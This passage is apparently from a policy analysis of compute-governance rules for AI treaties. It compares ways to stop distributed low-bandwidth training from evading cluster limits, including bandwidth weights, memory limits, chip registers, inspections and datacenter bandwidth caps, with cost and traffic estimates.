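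If the regulator used average traffic, the DiLoCo run would count for less than the ordinary one, although both used the same chips. The count would fall as developers became better at training over slow links, which is the opposite of what the regulator needs. Peak traffic would be a better measure, but a developer could spread its transfers evenly to lower its peak. Rahman estimates that nodes of 16 H100-equivalents could complete a run of more than 10^25 operations with under 40 Mbit/s of traffic per node.

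Traffic is also hard to verify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software-only monitor "trivially spoofable", because it runs on equipment that the owner controls. It took a reading every 15 seconds, too rarely to detect individual bursts. It covered only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it would have missed data that travelled by another route.

The equipment's rated speed avoids most of these problems, and an owner can look it up without special tools. But it gives full weight to any site with a fast cable, however the owner uses the cable. It is also ambiguous for home connections, because uploads and downloads have different speeds. For 375 nodes with average US broadband, the download speed of 310 Mbit/s would give a W of about 3,300. Rahman's row for the US average, which accounts for slower uploads, shows the same cost as the 100 Mbit/s row and gives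 a W of 1,991.

### Work that barely uses the links

The weights measure how well separate nodes can pretrain a model together. Serving users takes far less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a GPU produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second when running DeepSeek-R1, with two bytes per token. Sixteen GPUs would then send

16 × 10,000 × 2 = 320,000 bytes per second,

or about 2.6 Mbit/s. A 10 Mbit/s connection is fast enough for this, yet it has a weight of 0.004. A company could run a model for millions of users from such nodes while the regulator counted 1 chip in every 250.

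Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the nodes periodically need a new copy of the model. A 144-gigabyte copy takes 32 hours to download at 10 Mbit/s and about 20 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so slow links delay this work but don't rule it out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and so has much less data to send. They leave open how well bandwidth limits would restrain reinforcement learning or LoRA.

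If a regulator kept separate weights for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users, the count would again be close to the unweighted total. The owner can switch the same chips from one use to another, so the regulator would have to apply the highest of the three weights, and the weight for serving users is close to 1 at almost any network speed.

### The extra records

The regulator needs more information to calculate a weighted total than a plain one. It needs the location, number of chips and owner of every site for either total, and weighting also requires the speed of the connections. Small, poorly connected sites count for less in a weighted total, but the regulator still has to know about every one of them before it can calculate their weights.

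A network of 375 nodes has 70,125 pairs, and the formula does not specify how to combine their speeds into a single b for each site. If nine sites share fast fibre and a tenth uses broadband, the average speed would overstate the tenth site's connection, and the slowest speed would understate the other nine. A better rule might use each site's connection to the largest group of well-connected sites, but the regulator would then have to define that group, which is the original problem of defining a cluster.

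Li and colleagues' unit has a similar problem with rating the chips themselves. They rated the same hardware in two ways, one calibrated from measurements and the other based on manufacturers' specifications, and the results differed by as much as 74%. They take this as evidence for measuring what hardware delivers in practice. Buyers and sellers in a market can adjust to new measurements, but a company that faces penalties needs to calculate its own count in advance. Adding up rated capacity is less realistic, but it gives the company a much more predictable count.

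The weights would be more useful for planning inspections. A regulator could use the plain total to decide who must report, and W along with other evidence to decide which owners to inspect first. An error in the weights would delay an inspection instead of removing an owner from the register. Owners with slow links might still expect to be inspected later, so the regulator should choose some sites at random and reassess any owner who upgrades its connections.

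## What could replace or reinforce a definition based on wiring?

Link speed is a poor guide to training power because new methods keep lowering the speed a developer needs. A rule can rely less on link speed by limiting the memory of small clusters, classifying chips by what they do together, adding up everything an owner controls, or covering smaller sites. Inspectors can also slow the links in datacenters they already supervise, so that the chips there cannot join a large training run.

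### A limit on memory

A small node's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A rule that limits only computing speed leaves memory free, so a developer can choose slower chips that have a lot of it. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s count as only 15.8 H100-equivalents, but they have

50 × 80 = 4,000 GB

of accelerator memory, over three times the 1,280 GB of 16 H100s. That node can train a model with 250 billion parameters, while 16 H100s can manage about 91 billion. The larger model makes better use of a long run, and in Rahman's simulation its copies also lose less when the nodes average them.

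In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition in its draft treaty to cover any cluster with more speed or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The table applies both limits to the chips in Rahman's simulation.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit alone | Memory of that node | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
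| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 |

MIRI's announcement states that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the developer to use five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same increase in nodes but estimates that a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more, or about $46 million instead of $30.7 million. The announcement does not give the size of its run, so the two cost estimates may describe different cases. A developer willing to spend $30.7 million could probably find $46 million, so the additional sites are the more serious obstacle.

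The limit does not affect some runs. Rahman's cheapest hardware for 10^24 operations is two nodes of 16 H100s, which are exactly at both limits, so breaking the draft treaty's ban still costs $1.6 million. The two largest runs in the simulation also use H100s. Only the four runs in between, which use GH200s or A100s, become more expensive.

A developer can also make up for the smaller memory with a faster internet connection. At 1 Gbit/s, Rahman's cheapest hardware for 10^25 operations is 16 nodes of 16 H100s, which cost $12.9 million and comply with the memory limit. After the adjustment for model quality, that run is equivalent to 5.7 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6.4 × 10^24 for the original 34 nodes at 100 Mbit/s. MIRI's claim that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong. Rahman more cautiously describes evasion as more expensive and complicated,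 but still possible.

Inspectors can apply the limit easily because every chip of a given model has the same amount of memory. However, the limit does not count a server's ordinary memory, and a developer could move some of the training data there, though this would slow training.

Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since workstations and eight-GPU servers with 640 GB are well below the limit. But the amendment affects owners of older chips. A university could previously keep 50 A100s without registering them, but now has to register a cluster of just 17. At Rahman's prices, 17 A100s cost $119,000 and 17 H100s cost $425,000, so the rule now covers much cheaper clusters.

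### A test of joint use

MIRI's test for chips "networked to perform workloads together" contains no number that a better training method could make obsolete, but it is hard to prove that separate nodes work together.

Internet traffic provides little proof. Most of it is encrypted, so an observer can see only how much data a site sends and where the data goes. Rahman's nodes each need less than 40 Mbit/s, which is below the average US home upload speed. Their operator can vary the rate, insert pauses and route everything through intermediate servers so that no node contacts another directly. Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns but expects that a competent adversary could avoid detection.

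Inspecting a node itself would reveal more. It would normally contain a copy of the model, the software that exchanges updates and the address to which it sends them. An inspector who arrives at short notice may find enough to trace the other sites. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, since the United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors still need a reason to suspect a particular building. With newer methods, training also continues when a node disappears, so Rahman recommends inspecting all of a network's suspected sites together.

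Employees may know about violations that inspectors cannot see, and Rahman recommends rewarding those who report them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorised training. Such a programme needs no new hardware and becomes more useful as a developer hires more people to run more sites. It works less well against a government operating on its own territory, where an informant has no safe way to come forward.

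A rule could also shift the burden of proof. The draft by Scher and colleagues already presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A similar presumption could treat all the small nodes one person controls as a single cluster unless that person shows otherwise. In practice, this would come close to counting chips by owner.

### Totals by owner and a register of chips

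An aggregate threshold removes the need to prove what separate nodes are doing. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover even the smallest run in Rahman's simulation, which uses 32 H100s at two sites.

To add up an owner's chips, a regulator needs a register of who has them. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of searching for datacenters, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. Hidden sites are also hard to find, whereas chips can be tracked from the few companies that make them.

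Scher and colleagues' draft includes such a register, which lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and links. Governments must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. Broken chips stay in the count until inspectors certify their destruction. But the register covers only clusters above the limit. For smaller sets, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. An aggregate threshold would require them to register those sets too.

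Rahman considers a register especially effective against distributed training. A distributed run needs more chips than a centralized one, so the developer has more purchases to hide, and more sellers may keep records of them.

Counting only the chips a developer owns would miss too much. A developer could rent chips from five cloud companies and own none, or buy them through five shell companies. The rule would have to count chips by who controls their use, and cloud companies would have to report their larger customers. Rahman suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding chip purchases, much as financial investigators look for split payments. Such audits are more likely to expose a $441 million network than a $1.6 million one.

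Chips that confirm their own location could help keep the register accurate. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. Several servers can narrow the area, but distinguishing two buildings in the same city would take much greater precision. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an owner who extracted the key could load it onto another chip and have that chip reply from somewhere else.

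Rahman argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training, because the authorities would notice if many chips stopped replying. That is plausible for a network of 75,000 chips, but if only 32 stopped replying, the authorities could mistake this for ordinary breakdowns. Current chips lack the mechanism for these checks, and owners cannot add it unless the chips already have suitable firmware. A developer could meanwhile combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones, since newer training methods work with mixed hardware.

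The register's main weakness is chips that never enter it. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Governments that expect a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand, and some may refuse to let rivals inspect military datacenters. Tracking new chips from the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold, so a register that starts early will have fewer gaps.

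### A lower limit for each site

Barnett suggests lowering the size limit if a memory limit proves insufficient. A limit of 8 H100s would halve the speed and memory of each node. With 640 GB, a node could train a model of about 46 billion parameters, so a developer would have to accept a smaller model or split each copy of the model across several nodes connected by slow links.

The developer would also need at least twice as many sites. If, for illustration, each site had a 1% chance of being discovered each year, going from 34 sites to 68 would cut the chance that all of them stay hidden for 740 days from 50% to 25%.

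Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council of leading member states approves it, and any council member can veto it sooner. This would allow a quick response to a new training method, though governments would need much longer to find the small clusters that the new limit covered.

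The burden on ordinary users rises quickly if the limit is set below 16 H100-equivalents. A limit of 8 still exempts a standard eight-H100 server, because the definition covers only clusters above the limit, but a limit of 7 would include every such server. Two of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs together already slightly exceed 8 H100-equivalents, so a hospital or small company with one modern machine could be covered. Under a reporting rule it would fill in a form, but under the draft treaty it would have to keep the machine in a declared facility open to inspectors.

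A lower limit for each site and an aggregate threshold for each owner both depend on sales records. Once those records exist, counting by owner is more precise, because it identifies an owner with 100 servers without imposing the same duties on 100 unrelated owners with one server each. A lower limit for each site still helps when an owner has hidden its control behind other companies.

### Slower links inside declared datacenters

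The remaining option is to restrict what known chips can do. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips (often called a pod) with fast links inside it and very slow links to anything outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that each chip would exchange data at high speed only with approved chips in its own pod, and would shut down if it detected tampering.

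A strictly fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain because hardware fails. Rahman cites Meta's Llama 3.1, for which hardware failed about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a fault about every 16 days, and the owner would need a secure way to add replacements.

More flexible designs let a regulator change the limits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor, attached to the chip, that requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of destinations. The authority can add limits on bandwidth or time. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests encouraging the adoption of security hardware by letting buyers in less trusted countries import extra chips, up to roughly 1,700, if the chips have a "High Security" certificate.

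Scher and Thiergart propose a version that works with existing chips. A datacenter would install network equipment with a physical switch between normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, and a very low speed, such as 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors would check the switch and cables and leave cameras behind, without needing access to the owner's code or models.

They based the limit on Llama 3.1 running in pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training sends 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. Serving users requires far less. At 5,000 tokens per second for 16 chips and 17 bits per token, a pod needs

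5,000 × (128 ÷ 16) × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second,

about 1.5 million times less than training. Scher and Thiergart then allowed for low-communication methods by assuming that a developer could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Training would still need 13.1 MB/s, so a cap of 1 Mbit/s (0.125 MB/s) would make it about 100 times slower. Their allowance was generous at the time and still exceeds what the largest published run achieved. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged results every 30 steps and compressed 16-bit updates 73-fold, a reduction of about 2,200 times.

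Loading Llama 3.1 through the low cap would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could also use these periods to exchange training updates, but at 6.2 seconds per step it would train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than published experiments have tried. Letting data enter the pod only from a server that inspectors trust, and letting none leave, would prevent this exchange.

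The cap also does nothing about training within a pod. At 40% of rated 8-bit speed, 128 H100s can complete 10^24 operations in

10^24 ÷ (128 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 9.9 million seconds,

or 114 days. If the rule bans runs of that size, inspectors would need smaller pods or some other check on what the chips are doing.

### The experiment of July 2026

In a project supervised by MIRI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times the speed Scher and Thiergart had suggested. They used their two servers, which had four GPUs in all. For the training runs, they fine-tuned two small models, one of them the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also generated text, images and videos to check whether permitted work would stay below the limit.

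| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 0.0007 GB/s |
| Generating text | about 0.00001 GB/s |
| Limit | 0.001 GB/s |

Ordinary training exceeded the limit by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000, and even DiLoCo's bursts exceeded it by a factor of 150 to 200. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, reaching 70% of it, and would have exceeded Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap. Loading a model also broke the limit, which confirmed that any real system needs an exception for it.

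A DiLoCo run might escape detection if its nodes compressed their updates. The bursts in the test were easy to detect because the nodes sent uncompressed updates all at once. The run's 100 GB of traffic would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. If the nodes compressed their updates as much as Covenant-72B's nodes did, at least 73-fold, the total would fall to about 1.4 GB, which would take 23 minutes at the same speed. This traffic would stay below both the speed limit and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's separate alarm at 2 GB per hour if it were spread evenly over a run of an hour or more. They did not test compression, and they acknowledge that a dangerous run might need substantially less traffic than theirs.

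Evading the limit is harder with a larger model. With the same compression, sending one update for a 405-billion-parameter model would take about three hours at 1 MB/s. At 6.2 seconds per step, a pod would complete 1,800 steps in that time, compared with 500 between exchanges in the experiment. Pods that processed four times as much text per step would complete only about 450. A limit of 1 MB/s therefore leaves little margin if developers combine the best published methods, and Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s is safer.

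Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several other reasons for caution. They tested four GPUs, but serving one large model in a production datacenter may involve dozens of chips and much more traffic between machines. They did not test the everyday experiments that take up a significant share of companies' computing, or scientific work such as weather simulation. A hard limit in the network equipment would avoid their software monitor's problem with short bursts, but someone would still have to look for hidden connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that otherwise obey the limit.

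### Why Rahman rejects caps on internet connections

Rahman places bandwidth caps among the least viable countermeasures, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin call them promising, but they are discussing caps in different places. Rahman considers secret nodes that the authorities have not found and that use ordinary internet connections. To make a run of 10^25 operations prohibitively expensive, a government would have to cap every connection that might serve such a node at around 10 Mbit/s, about a thirtieth of the average US home download speed. This would hurt households and businesses far more than a developer who could arrange a better connection illegally.

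Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a cap on network speed for declared datacenters. Inspectors know where the chips are and can examine the cables, and the datacenters can still serve text to users well at speeds that would be too slow for home internet. The cap prevents declared chips from joining a secret training run, but has no effect on chips that the owner never declared.

Rahman also rated the other countermeasures:

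| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
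| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are judgements, and the simulation is directly relevant only to those for the memory limit and the caps. No measure is rated highly effective against a state. Rahman argues for combining them because a memory limit forces a developer to use more nodes, which creates more purchases that can be traced through a register and more potential informants. The register's low burden rating assumes that it works mainly through manufacturers and large owners. Extending it to every small set of chips would involve many more people.

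The next table compares the five remedies from an inspector's point of view.

| Remedy | What an inspector must know | What it misses | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Number and model of the chips at a site | Nodes of 16 H100s, and many small nodes together | Owners of 17 or more older chips with large memories |
| Joint-use test | What the chips do and which other sites take part | Networks that leave no evidence or informant | Few honest owners, unless they must prove that their sites work separately |
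| Total by owner or controller | Every chip's holder, and the links between companies and their customers | Smuggled or stockpiled chips and hidden control | Chip sellers, cloud companies and organisations with many small sites |
| Lower limit per site | Where even single servers are | Networks of still smaller nodes | Universities, hospitals and small companies |
| Bandwidth caps in declared datacenters | Every connection into and out of each pod | Undeclared chips, training inside a pod and very low-communication methods | Datacenter operators, especially those that move large files or train permitted models |
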